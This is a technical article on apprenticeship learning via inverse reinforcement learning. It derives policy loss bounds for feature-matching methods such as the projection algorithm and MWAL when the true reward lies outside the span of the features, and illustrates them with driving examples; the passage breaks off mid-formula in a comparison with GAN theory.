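# Policy loss bounds for apprenticeship learning when the true reward is not a linear function of the features

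## Apprenticeship learning and the assumption of a linear reward

Apprenticeship learning teaches a machine a task by demonstration. An expert performs the task, the machine records what happens, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that does about as well. In reinforcement learning, a designer instead writes down a numerical score, the reward, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Apprenticeship learning is useful because, for many tasks, nobody knows how to write that score. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed they could put numbers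 on those trade-offs, and showing someone how to drive is much easier.

Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer can list, even if the weights are unknown. Under this assumption, a learner whose feature totals match the expert's earns about as much reward as the expert. The assumption is still common. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook based on a Stanford course, begins its account of the subject with it. In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, Morales and Ferreri (2026) fitted a weighted sum of hand-designed features to 409 minutes of driving by ten pairs of people in single-passenger vehicles. Real preferences may well not have this form, and it is unclear how much of the guarantee holds when they do not.

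### Values, occupancy measures and feature expectations

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, the state describes the car's lane and the traffic around it. Three of the five actions steer the car into a lane, and the other two take it off the road to the left or right. The car moves at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than the other cars, so it sometimes has to drive on the grass to avoid a crash.

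A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Write R*(s) for the true reward in state s, a number between −1 and 1. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the value of a policy is the expected discounted total:

V(π) = E[R*(s₀) + γR*(s₁) + γ²R*(s₂) + …]

The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, or ten seconds of driving in a simulator that runs at ten steps a second.

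The learner knows everything in this description except R*. It learns from demonstrations instead. One of the two researchers drove in the simulator for two minutes, which produced 1,200 samples. If π_E is the expert's policy, the policy loss of a learned policy π is V(π_E) − V(π), with both values measured under the true reward.

Features supply the link between the demonstrations and the missing reward. A feature vector φ(s) lists k numbers about the state, each between 0 and 1 in Abbeel and Ng's setting. Their simulator had 15 features. Five indicated the car's lane, counting the two off-road strips as lanes, and ten indicated the distance to the nearest car in that lane. The linear assumption is that R*(s) = w·φ(s) for some vector of weights w. The value of any policy then follows in one line:

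V(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. For the feature "in the right lane", the entry in μ(π) is the expected discounted time in the right lane. Two policies with equal feature expectations have the same value for any reward weights w.

For a reward of any other shape, the corresponding object is the occupancy measure. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, define it as the normalised discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state–action pair:

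d_π(s,a) = (1−γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a}]

The factor 1−γ makes the entries sum to 1. Averaging the reward over this distribution and multiplying by the effective horizon gives the value, with no assumption about the reward's form:

V(π) = ⟨R*, d_π⟩ / (1−γ)

The angle brackets stand for the sum, over all states (or state–action pairs), of reward times occupancy. Feature expectations obey the same formula with φ in place of R*, so μ(π) summarizes d_π in k numbers. This summary can be very coarse. Abbeel and Ng also tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, which they divided into 64 square blocks with one feature each. An occupancy measure over those states has 16,384 entries, while the feature expectations have 64. Those 64 numbers determined a policy's value only because every cell in a block carried the same reward.

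### Recovering the reward and doing as well as the expert

Work on learning from demonstrations has two goals that are easily confused. One is to recover the reward itself. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed that problem and characterised the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. This set always contains more than one reward. As Gammelli and colleagues point out, setting every weight to zero makes every policy optimal, which gives no information about what the expert wanted. Recovering the reward therefore requires a further principle for choosing among the candidates.

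The other goal, and the only one relevant here, is to find a policy that does as well as the expert. A learner can have no policy loss even if its weights are badly wrong. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the true reward, because its performance guarantee depends only on matching feature expectations.

The expert does not have to be optimal either. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximise the reward, "without necessarily succeeding". The identity V(π) = w·μ(π) holds for every policy, so a learner that matches a mediocre driver's feature expectations drives about as well as that driver. Policy loss is always measured against the expert, so it is negative if the learner does better.

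Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment had no specified true reward, so they could not report policy loss and compared feature expectations instead. For the style they called "nice", the demonstrator and the learned policy both spent about 60% of the time in the right lane, and they spent 13% and 9% in the left lane, respectively. This fairly close match is evidence of good driving only to the extent that a weighted sum of those features captures what good driving is.

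### How a reward leaves the span

The span of the features is the set of all rewards of the form w·φ, for any weights w. A reward can fall outside the span because the driver cares about something that no feature measures. Abbeel and Ng's list of driving concerns includes not changing lanes too often, but their 15 features give only the current lane and the gap to the nearest car. Adding up these features over time gives the time spent in each lane but not the number of lane changes. In this case a designer could easily fix the problem by adding a feature for steering out of the current lane, since features may depend on actions as well as states.

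Other omissions are harder to repair. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, describe a human driver who judges a scene by its meaning while the car has only cameras and distance sensors. They model the learner as having, for instance, only some of the features on which the true reward depends. The reward is linear in the driver's features but not in the car's. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a related case where the records omit observations that may have guided the demonstrator.

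A reward can also fall outside the span of the features even when the data include every relevant quantity, because "linear" means linear in the features as the designer wrote them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) uses data from a highway game in which points accrue at a rate that grows with the square of the car's speed. The recorded state includes speed but not its square. If speed v is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and is the only feature, and the reward is v², the best linear approximation is about 0.83v, which is off by as much as 0.17. Designers often handle this kind of curvature by choosing a different feature by hand. The drivers in Morales and Ferreri's study kept about 1.4 metres apart, but a weight on raw distance could only have favoured being as close or as far apart as possible. Morales and Ferreri therefore used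 the deviation from a preferred distance as the feature.

Interactions between features are easier to overlook. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, simulated a driver who goes as fast as possible but, within two car-lengths of a police vehicle, avoids exceeding twice the speed of traffic. The reward for going fast depends on whether police are near, and separate weights on speed and police proximity cannot express that.

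A stripped-down version with two yes/no features makes the failure exact. Let f = 1 when the car is speeding and p = 1 when police are near. Suppose the driver gets 1 for speeding with no police about, −1 for speeding next to them, and 0 otherwise. The best weights are 1/3 on f and −2/3 on p:

| Situation | f | p | True reward | Best linear reward | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not speeding, no police | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
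| Speeding, no police | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Not speeding, police near | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2/3 | 2/3 |
| Speeding, police near | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1/3 | −2/3 |

The last column is the residual e = R* − w·φ, the difference between the true reward and the linear reward. No other weights bring the largest absolute residual below 2/3. Subtracting the two residuals above the bottom row from the one in the bottom row cancels the weights and gives −2 for every w, so at least one of the three must have an absolute value of 2/3 or more.

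Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, give this quantity a name. The representation error is the smallest achievable maximum absolute residual over the weights that a method allows:

ε_R = min over allowed w of maxₛ |R*(s) − w·φ(s)|

A reward is realizable if some allowed w makes the residual zero in every state. The reward in the police example is not realizable, and ε_R = 2/3 on a reward scale from −1 to 1.

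### Weights that are too large or have the wrong sign

The definition refers to "allowed" weights because methods restrict the weights. Abbeel and Ng require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1 (‖w‖₁ ≤ 1), which keeps the reward between −1 and 1. Gammelli and colleagues limit the Euclidean length of w to 1, a looser condition under which the reward can reach √k. Syed and Schapire require non-negative weights that sum to exactly 1. A reward can therefore lie inside the span and still not be realizable for a particular method.

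This happens easily in the police example if the learner has a third feature, the product f·p, which is 1 only when the car is speeding near police. The reward is then exactly f − 2fp. The absolute values of those weights sum to 3, which exceeds Abbeel and Ng's limit even though the reward stays between −1 and 1. Within the limit, the new feature does not reduce the representation error. A weight of a on f leaves a residual of 1 − a when the car speeds with no police nearby. The remaining weight is at most 1 − a, so the linear reward when the car speeds near police is at least 2a − 1, and the residual there is at least 2a. The larger of these two residuals is minimized at a = 1/3, so ε_R is still 2/3.

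With the third feature, however, a learner that matches all three feature expectations exactly has no policy loss, because V(π) = w·μ(π) holds for weights of any size. Large weights only magnify the effect of any remaining mismatch. Dividing the reward by 3 would bring the weights within the limit without changing how policies rank. A positive ε_R can therefore mean that the features leave out something the reward depends on, or merely that the limit on the weights is tight. Only the former can cause policy loss when the match is exact.

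Some methods rely on assumed signs for the reward weights. Syed and Schapire's driving simulator had three features, for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and going fast, all coded so that higher is better. Their "bad" expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, averaging 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced both rates, while Syed and Schapire's method drove at medium speed with no collisions or departures. This is a large improvement on the expert if the assumed signs are right. But if the expert actually preferred crashing, the true reward has negative weights, and the learner loses most of what the expert valued.

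Syed and Schapire suggest adding a negated copy of any feature whose weight has an unknown sign. Adding negated copies of all k features, plus one feature that is always zero to absorb unused weight, covers every reward that Abbeel and Ng's limit permits, but Syed and Schapire's algorithm then goes back to imitating the expert. Sign restrictions are still used in practice. Morales and Ferreri reverse the sign of progress along the route, the one quantity that should count in favour of a plan, and then force all the fitted weights to be non-negative.

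### How restrictive the assumption is

Abbeel and Ng wrote of the linear reward that, with a sufficiently rich set of features, "this assumption is fairly unrestrictive". If every state–action pair has its own feature, any reward is linear in the features. But using that many features gives up the compact summary that made feature expectations attractive, and the designer of a shorter list has no obvious way to tell whether it is rich enough. Levine and colleagues remark that good linear features are often hard to guarantee in practice. They also acknowledge that they chose their test problems to be difficult for linear methods, so the police driver example shows that non-linear rewards are possible, but not that they are common. Abbeel and Ng themselves listed rewards that are non-linear in the features as an important problem still to be solved.

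Suppose the reward lies outside the span of the features and the learner matches the expert's feature expectations perfectly. Then the linear part of the reward contributes nothing to the policy loss, and any loss comes from the residual. With only f and p as features, a learner could speed as much as the expert and spend as much time near police, but speed at exactly the wrong moments. How much value can it lose that way?

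## What feature matching guarantees when the reward is linear

When the reward is linear, an exact match of feature expectations rules out any policy loss, and Abbeel and Ng show that an approximate match keeps the loss very small. Write μ_E for the expert's feature expectations, and suppose that those of the learned policy π come within a matching tolerance ε of them: ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length of a vector. Then:

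(1) |V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w·μ(π) − w·μ_E|

(2) = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)|

(3) ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂

(4) ≤ 1 · ε = ε

Only line (1) uses the linearity of the reward, which lets us replace each value with the inner product of the weights and the feature expectations. Line (3) follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. Line (4) holds because Abbeel and Ng require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1, so the weight vector's Euclidean length is also at most 1.

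The guarantee doesn't require knowing w, and it holds however the learner found π. The tolerance ε is in units of total value, not reward per step. With γ = 0.99 and non-negative weights, values range from 0 to 100, so ε = 10 is a tenth of that range.

### The projection algorithm

The inequality turns learning into a search in space. Each policy corresponds to a point with k coordinates, its feature expectations, and the learner has to get within ε of the expert's point. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm keeps a current point μ̄ and moves it closer in each iteration:

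1. Pick any policy π₀, compute its feature expectations and set μ̄ = μ(π₀).
2. Guess the weights w = μ_E − μ̄. Features that the expert accumulates more of get positive weights, and features that the expert accumulates less of get negative ones.
3. Stop if the length of w is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, treat w·φ as the reward, find the best policy for it by ordinary reinforcement learning, and compute that policy's feature expectations.
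5. Draw the straight line through μ̄ and the new policy's point, move μ̄ to the place on that line closest to μ_E (the projection), and return to step 2.

The guessed weights are really just a direction to search in, and they change in every iteration.

Abbeel and Ng also give a max-margin version. It picks the weight vector w, of length at most 1, that maximizes the expert's smallest lead over the policies found so far, and it stops when that lead is at most ε. Finding w is the same problem that a support vector machine solves to separate two sets of points, and it requires a quadratic programming solver. On the 128-by-128 grid, the projection version converged slightly faster than the max-margin version.

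### Why the output is a mixture of policies

A simple example shows what the algorithm has found when it stops. Suppose a car chooses the left or right lane at every step, there is one feature for each lane, and γ = 0.9, so the effective horizon is 10. The expert picks a lane at random each time, which gives μ_E = (5, 5). The algorithm starts from "always left", whose feature expectations are (10, 0). The guessed weights are then (−5, 5), and the best policy for them is "always right", at (0, 10). The line between these two points passes through (5, 5), so the distance to μ_E is zero and the algorithm stops.

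Yet neither policy drives like the expert. Each is about 7.1 away from μ_E, and if only the left lane carries a reward, "always right" earns 0 where the expert earns 5. The max-margin version has the same problem. When it stops, for every possible w its set contains a policy nearly as good as the expert's, but which policy that is depends on the unknown w.

A person can choose among the candidate policies, as Abbeel and Ng did by inspection in their driving experiments. They point out that a designer never has to look at more than k + 1 candidates. The alternative is a mixed policy, which draws one policy at random at the start of an episode and follows it throughout. Its feature expectations are the average of the individual policies' feature expectations, weighted by their probabilities. Choosing between the two lane policies with equal probability therefore gives exactly (5, 5), and the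 inequality applies.

Mixed policies are odd to deploy. Syed (2010) notes in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* that the guarantee holds only on average over the initial random choice of policy. In any single episode, the driver following the mixed policy stays in one lane from start to finish.

The lottery is unnecessary. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) shows how to convert any mixed policy into an ordinary one. The method averages the occupancy measures of the component policies, weighted by their mixing probabilities. The converted policy then chooses actions in each state in proportion to the averaged occupancy. In the lane example, it picks a lane at random at every step, as the expert does. It has the same occupancy measure as the mixture, and therefore the same value under any reward, linear or not.

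### How many iterations and demonstrations

Each iteration of the projection algorithm brings μ̄ closer to μ_E. Let d be the current distance between them. The expert's own policy was available in step 4, so the best policy for w scores at least as well as the expert under w, which means its point lies at least as far along the direction of w as μ_E does. The line from μ̄ to that point therefore passes closer to μ_E than μ̄ is. No two policies' points are more than D = √k/(1−γ) apart, so the new distance is at most d·D/√(D² + d²).

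This is a big improvement while d is large and a tiny one when d is small, which is why tight tolerances are expensive. Abbeel and Ng conclude that the algorithm stops after at most

O( k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1−γ)ε) ) )

iterations. That count takes μ_E as known. In practice, the learner estimates it by averaging over m demonstrations, and a second theorem gives the number that suffices for the policy loss to stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

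m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

The proof allots half of the tolerance ε to estimation error and half to the algorithm. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded samples is likely to stray from its mean. With enough demonstrations, it keeps each of the k entries in the estimate within ε/(2√k) of its true value, so the whole vector is off by at most ε/2. The algorithm then has to bring the learner within ε/2 of the estimate. When the reward is linear, the number of demonstrations needed therefore depends on the number of features but not on the number of states, which appears in neither bound.

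For the grid with 64 features, γ = 0.99, a tolerance of ε = 10 and a 5% chance of failure, the second theorem's guarantee requires about 100,000 demonstrations, and the constants in the proof of the first theorem allow up to about 260,000 iterations. These are worst-case figures. Abbeel and Ng report that a few demonstrations were enough to approach the expert's performance in their experiments, and their convergence plot covers only 30 iterations.

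The bound is loose partly because it allows for all 64 features to equal 1 at once. On the grid, exactly one feature equals 1 at a time, since the agent is always in a single block. Any two feature expectation vectors are therefore at most √2/(1−γ) apart, and the same geometric argument gives about 5,300 iterations.

Syed later replaced the projection with a plain average of all the points found so far, which removes the logarithm from the bound and eliminates the need for a quadratic programming solver. By that bound, the example needs 25,600 iterations without special assumptions about the features.

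Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, recognised the projection algorithm as a case of the Frank-Wolfe method, a general optimisation method from 1956. Their variant also reduces the weight on policies that no longer help match the expert's feature expectations, and for a given problem its iteration count grows only with log(1/ε). Matching the features therefore takes less computation, but line (1) is still needed to draw a conclusion about value from the match.

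### A game against the worst reward

Feature matching counts exceeding the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, as an error, just like falling short of them. For example, a learner that stays on the road more than the expert is as far from μ_E as one that stays on it less by the same amount. Syed and Schapire instead look for a policy that does well relative to the expert under the least favourable reward.

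They set this up as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The policy player chooses a mixed policy ψ. The reward player chooses weights w that are non-negative and sum to 1, and tries to make ψ look as bad as possible next to the expert. Features now lie between −1 and 1. The value of the game is:

v* = max over ψ of min over w of w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E)

The reward player can minimize ψ's lead over the expert by putting all the weight on the feature where that lead is smallest. So v* is the largest margin by which some policy can beat the expert on every feature at once. If a policy's feature expectations exceed the expert's by 3 for speed and by 1 for safety, its value is at least 1 higher than the expert's under any allowed reward.

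The game value is never negative. Syed and colleagues point out that the policy player can choose the expert's own policy, whose lead over itself is zero. Syed and Schapire's original argument is less direct because their policy player can mix only deterministic policies, whereas the expert may act at random. They use von Neumann's minimax theorem, under which the value of such a game does not depend on who moves first. If the reward player moves first, the reward is fixed, and every Markov decision process with a fixed reward has a deterministic policy at least as good as any other, including the expert's.

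Writing the game out in full is hopeless, since it has one column for every deterministic policy. The grid has 16,384 cells and four actions, so the number of columns has 9,865 digits. Syed and Schapire's algorithm, called MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning), only ever looks at the columns it needs:

1. Estimate μ_E from the demonstrations, choose a number of rounds T, and set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), which is slightly below 1.
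2. Give every feature a raw weight W(i) = 1.
3. At the start of each round, divide the raw weights by their sum to get w.
4. Find the best policy for the reward w·φ, or one close to the best.
5. Compute that policy's feature expectations μ.
6. Rescale its lead on each feature to a number between 0 and 1: g(i) = ((1−γ)(μ(i) − μ_E(i)) + 2)/4.
7. Multiply W(i) by β raised to the power g(i), and start the next round at step 3.
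8. After T rounds, return the mixed policy that draws each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

The update in step 7 shrinks weights most for the features where the policy is ahead of the expert. After the division in step 3, the features where the policy lags have a larger share of the weight, so the next policy improves on them. In the two-lane example, the weights start out equal, and both lanes are equally good. If the algorithm breaks the tie by choosing "always left", the left lane's weight falls below the right lane's, so the algorithm chooses "always right" in the next round. The weights are then equal again. Over an even number of rounds, the average is the expert's (5, 5).

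### Why the rounds grow only with ln k

If the reward is linear with allowed weights w*, the policy that MWAL returns satisfies V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε′ = ε/3, it suffices that

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1−γ))²) and m ≥ 2/(ε′(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

Syed and Schapire's full theorem has further terms for imperfect planning, truncated demonstrations and representation error, all taken as zero here. Zahavy and colleagues give a compact proof of the main part. In the table below, π_t and w_t are the policy and weights in round t, and r_T is an error that shrinks as the number of rounds grows:

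| Step | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| v* ≤ average over rounds of max over π of w_t·(μ(π) − μ_E) | The best reply to any particular weights gains at least the game value |
| = average over rounds of w_t·(μ(π_t) − μ_E) | π_t is the best policy for w_t |
| ≤ min over w of w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E) + r_T | The weight update does almost as well as the best fixed weights, and ψ averages the policies |
| ≤ w*·(μ(ψ) − μ_E) + r_T | The true weights are among those allowed |
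| = V(ψ) − V(π_E) + r_T | **The reward is linear** |

Syed's longer proof, which also tracks the estimation errors, likewise converts feature expectations into value only in its last line. The earlier steps concern a game over feature expectations and would hold even if the true reward were unrelated to the features.

The third row is where ln k comes from. The raw weights add up to k at the start, and each round multiplies their sum by at most 1 − (1−β)w_t·g_t, where g_t is the vector of rescaled leads. The weight of any single feature i can never exceed the sum, and after T rounds that weight is β raised to the total of its rescaled leads. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

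(1−β) Σₜ w_t·g_t ≤ ln k + ln(1/β) Σₜ g_t(i).

The number of features, k, enters only through the starting total, so it appears as ln k after we take the logarithm. With the β from step 1, the average shortfall against the best fixed weights shrinks in proportion to √(ln k / T).

This makes a large difference when there are many features. The table below uses the earlier settings (γ = 0.99, ε = 10, δ = 5%) and the constants in the proofs. The random rewards on Abbeel and Ng's grid had non-negative weights summing to 1, so both guarantees apply to them.

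| Features | Projection, iterations | MWAL, iterations | Projection, demonstrations | MWAL, demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 260,000 | 17,000 | 100,000 | 14,000 |
| 640 | 3,200,000 | 26,000 | 1,300,000 | 18,000 |

The saving in demonstrations comes more from the analysis than from the algorithm. Because the weights sum to 1, an error of ε′ in every entry of μ_E shifts the value by at most ε′, so the entries do not need to become more accurate as k grows. Syed and Schapire believe that the same reasoning applies to the projection algorithm. Zahavy and colleagues note that methods like MWAL cannot do better than 1/ε² iterations, so their own variant should be faster when the tolerance is very small.

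Syed and colleagues later replaced the rounds with a single linear program. It solves for the occupancy measure directly and maximises a number B, subject to the learner's lead on every feature being at least B and to the constraints that define a valid occupancy measure. This method has the same guarantee as MWAL, returns an ordinary policy, and ran up to a hundred times faster in their experiments.

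### Tied to the expert, or free to do better

The two approaches promise different things. Matching bounds the learner on both sides:

V(π_E) − ε ≤ V(π) ≤ V(π_E) + ε

The game bounds it only from below:

V(π) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε

A positive v* works as insurance against a poor expert, provided that the designer has the signs of the features right.

In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, the "fast" expert drove at top speed and did not care about collisions, hitting 1.1 cars per second. The projection algorithm reproduced that rate, while MWAL drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. No policy can beat top speed, so the best possible lead on the speed feature was zero, and v* was zero too. The theorem therefore guaranteed only that MWAL would match the expert, not that it would drive more safely. Syed's thesis offers an explanation for the safer driving, which is that under certain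 conditions on the game, the multiplicative-weights method settles on a policy that makes the worst comparison with the expert as good as possible, then the second worst, and so on.

The game can also be solved without an expert by setting μ_E to zero. The solution is the policy with the best guaranteed value across all allowed rewards. In the simulator, this policy drove at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road.

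Adding negated copies of the features turns the method back into imitation. A policy that exceeds the expert on a feature falls short by the same amount on the negated copy. Since the game value v* cannot be negative, an optimal policy must match the expert exactly on both.

### The guarantee today

Researchers still build on the linear case. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) assumes that the true reward is a linear combination of known features. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) aims to match the whole distribution of the expert's total reward, not just its average. It includes a variant for unknown rewards that are linear in known features, a setting it describes as common in the field.

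The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues presents the max-margin algorithm and the inequality in much the same form as Abbeel and Ng did in 2004, with one important difference. When the textbook's algorithm stops, it returns the single policy that best matches the expert's features instead of a mixture. In the two-lane example, that policy is 7.1 away from the expert, however small ε is.

The textbook's assumption that the expert is optimal makes the problem less serious. A driver who picks lanes at random is optimal only if both lanes give the same reward, in which case the policy "always right" loses nothing. More generally, if a mixture exactly matches an optimal expert, every policy in it must be optimal, because none can beat the expert and their average equals the expert's value. But that reasoning, like the inequality, assumes a linear reward, and the textbook's derivation has no term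 for a nonlinear one.

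## Upper bounds that add an approximation-error term

The missing term is easy to supply. Take any weight vector w, whether or not the learner ever considered it, and let e = R* − w·φ be the residual. The value of a policy is then w·μ(π) plus the residual's contribution, ⟨e, d_π⟩/(1−γ). Subtracting the learner's value from the expert's gives

V(π_E) − V(π) = w·(μ_E − μ(π)) + ⟨e, d_E − d_π⟩/(1−γ)

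where d_E is the expert's occupancy measure. This is an identity, with nothing rounded off. The mismatch term, w·(μ_E − μ(π)), vanishes when the feature expectations match. The residual term depends on where the two policies spend their time, which the feature expectations only partly determine.

The division of the loss between the two terms depends on w. In the police example, suppose the expert spends 40% of its discounted time speeding with no police nearby, 20% driving slowly near police, and the rest driving slowly with no police nearby. The learner does the same, except that it spends 5% of its discounted time speeding near police instead of speeding with no police nearby. With γ = 0.99, the expert's value is 40 and the learner's is 30. Both speed equally often, but the total for the police feature is 25 for the learner and 20 for the expert, so the matching tolerance is ε = 5.

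| Weights on f and p | Loss from mismatch | Loss from residual | Largest absolute residual | Upper bound on total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 200 |
| 1/3, −2/3 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 2/3 | 137 |
| 1, −2 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 411 |

The last column comes from bounding the two terms separately. As in the linear case, the mismatch term is at most ‖w‖₂ε. For the residual term, each occupancy measure sums to 1, so the absolute differences between the two add up to at most 2. Writing ‖e‖∞ for the largest absolute residual, we get

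V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ ‖w‖₂ε + 2‖e‖∞/(1−γ)

This bound holds for every w, so the tightest version uses the smallest right-hand side, which is 137 in the table. That is far above the true loss of 10 because the bound also covers learners that never visit a state the expert visits, whereas these two policies differ in only 5% of their time. This example does not show how close a feature-matching learner can come to the worst case.

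### What the O() hides

Abbeel and Ng remark briefly that if the reward has a residual e, the algorithm "still enjoys a graceful degradation of performance", and the learner does worse than the expert by no more than O(‖e‖∞). This is correct for a fixed discount factor γ, because 2/(1−γ) is then a constant, and O() notation leaves out constant factors. But with γ = 0.99 the constant is 200, so a residual of 0.05, on a reward scale from −1 to 1, adds 10 to the bound.

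The bound degrades gracefully in the sense that the penalty grows only in proportion to the residual. Values here range from −100 to 100, so a penalty of 10 is 5% of the range, and that percentage is the same for any γ because the range also grows with the effective horizon. But the values of sensible policies rarely differ by nearly as much as the full range. In the police example, the expert earns 40 and a driver who never speeds earns 0, so a penalty of 10 is a quarter of what the expert gains by speeding.

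Syed and Schapire made the factor explicit in their full theorem for MWAL, which has a term 2ε_R/(1−γ), where ε_R is the representation error over the weights that MWAL allows. Syed proves it with a short lemma. The linear reward is off by at most ε_R at each step, and the discount weights sum to 1/(1−γ), so replacing the true reward with the linear one changes any policy's value by at most ε_R/(1−γ). The proof makes this replacement once for the learner and once for the expert, which gives the 2. Syed and Schapire keep the 2 in the version of MWAL that runs without an expert, although ε_R/(1−γ) would be enough there because the proof only needs to convert one policy's value.

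The theorem puts this penalty next to the errors that come from running the algorithm in practice:

V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − (3ε′ + ε_P + 2ε_F + 2ε_H + 2ε_R/(1−γ))

| Error | Where it comes from | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| ε′ | Too few rounds (counted once) and too few demonstrations (counted twice) | More rounds, more demonstrations |
| ε_P | The planner's policy in each round is not quite the best | More planning |
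| ε_F | Inexact feature expectations for the learner's policies | More simulation |
| ε_H | Demonstrations stop after H steps | Longer demonstrations |
| ε_R | No allowed weights reproduce the true reward | Different features or different limits on the weights |

Only ε_R is multiplied by 1/(1−γ), because it is an error per step, while the others are already errors in discounted totals. Unlike ε_R, the others also shrink with more effort, sometimes very quickly. For example, with γ = 0.99, demonstrations of 461 steps reduce ε_H to 1, and another 230 steps reduce it to 0.1.

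More rounds or demonstrations do not reduce ε_R. For the 64-feature grid, 17,000 rounds and 14,000 demonstrations were enough to guarantee a loss of at most 10 when the reward was linear and the other errors were zero. With ε_R = 0.05, the same numbers of rounds and demonstrations guarantee only a loss of at most 20, and increasing them cannot bring the guarantee below 10 unless the game value v* is positive. A positive v* offsets the penalty from ε_R, and cancels it if some policy exceeds the expert's value by 10 on every feature.

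Syed notes that this error analysis also applies to the projection algorithm, with minor changes. The approximation term plays a different role in a later bound by Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*. Their term, ε_approx, measures how well a small set of functions can represent occupancy measures and value functions. They still assume that the true cost (a reward with its sign reversed) is a weighted average of known features. A cost outside that class would add 2ε_R to their bound, or 2ε_R/(1−γ) in the units used here, since they multiply all values by 1−γ. They argue that the assumption need not be restrictive, because the features can be arbitrarily complex non-linear functions that another algorithm has learned from raw observations. Such features may well make ε_R small, but the bound has no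 term that measures it.

### A closer fit can need larger weights

The bound also holds for weights larger than a method allows. In the police example with the product feature f·p added, the best weights within Abbeel and Ng's limit leave a residual term of 133. The exact weights, 1 on f and −2 on f·p, exceed that limit but reduce the residual term to zero. Their Euclidean length is √5, so a learner whose three feature expectations are within a Euclidean distance of 10 of the expert's loses at most 10√5, or about 22.

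Larger weights are not always so beneficial. Suppose a car has two speed readings, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The reading φ₁ comes from satellite positioning, and φ₂ comes from the wheels and is higher by 0.01 whenever the tyres slip. Let g = 1 when the tyres slip and 0 otherwise, so φ₂ = φ₁ + 0.01g. A stunt driver wants to skid as much as possible, so R* = g.

The weights (−100, 100) reproduce this reward exactly, since 100(φ₂ − φ₁) = g. Their length is about 141, so a matching tolerance of 0.1 gives a loss bound of about 14. The loss can reach 14. This happens if the learner's total for φ₁ is 0.07 too high and its total for φ₂ is 0.07 too low, because it then skids for 14 fewer discounted steps than the expert. With weights inside Abbeel and Ng's limit, the largest residual is at least 0.99, because a car can skid at low speed or grip at high speed, and the bound rises to about 198.

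The large weights are therefore the right choice for the analysis, but they increase the number of demonstrations needed. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the learner would have to match the features to within about 0.07. With two features, γ = 0.99 and a 5% chance of failure, Abbeel and Ng's formula then gives about 35 million demonstrations, compared with about 1,750 for a reward within their limit. A rich list of features thus makes the linear assumption harmless only if it can express the reward with weights of moderate size; having the reward in the span is not enough. A designer who knew about the problem could replace φ₂ with a suitably scaled difference between the readings, but that requires knowledge of the reward that apprenticeship learning is meant to do without.

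The same trade-off appears in the theory of generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which learn to produce samples that a second network cannot tell from real data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs*, consider two distributions that nearly agree on a class of test functions, and ask how far they can disagree on a function g outside the class. Their answer is at most

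inf over r ≥ 0 of { 2ε(r) + r·d }

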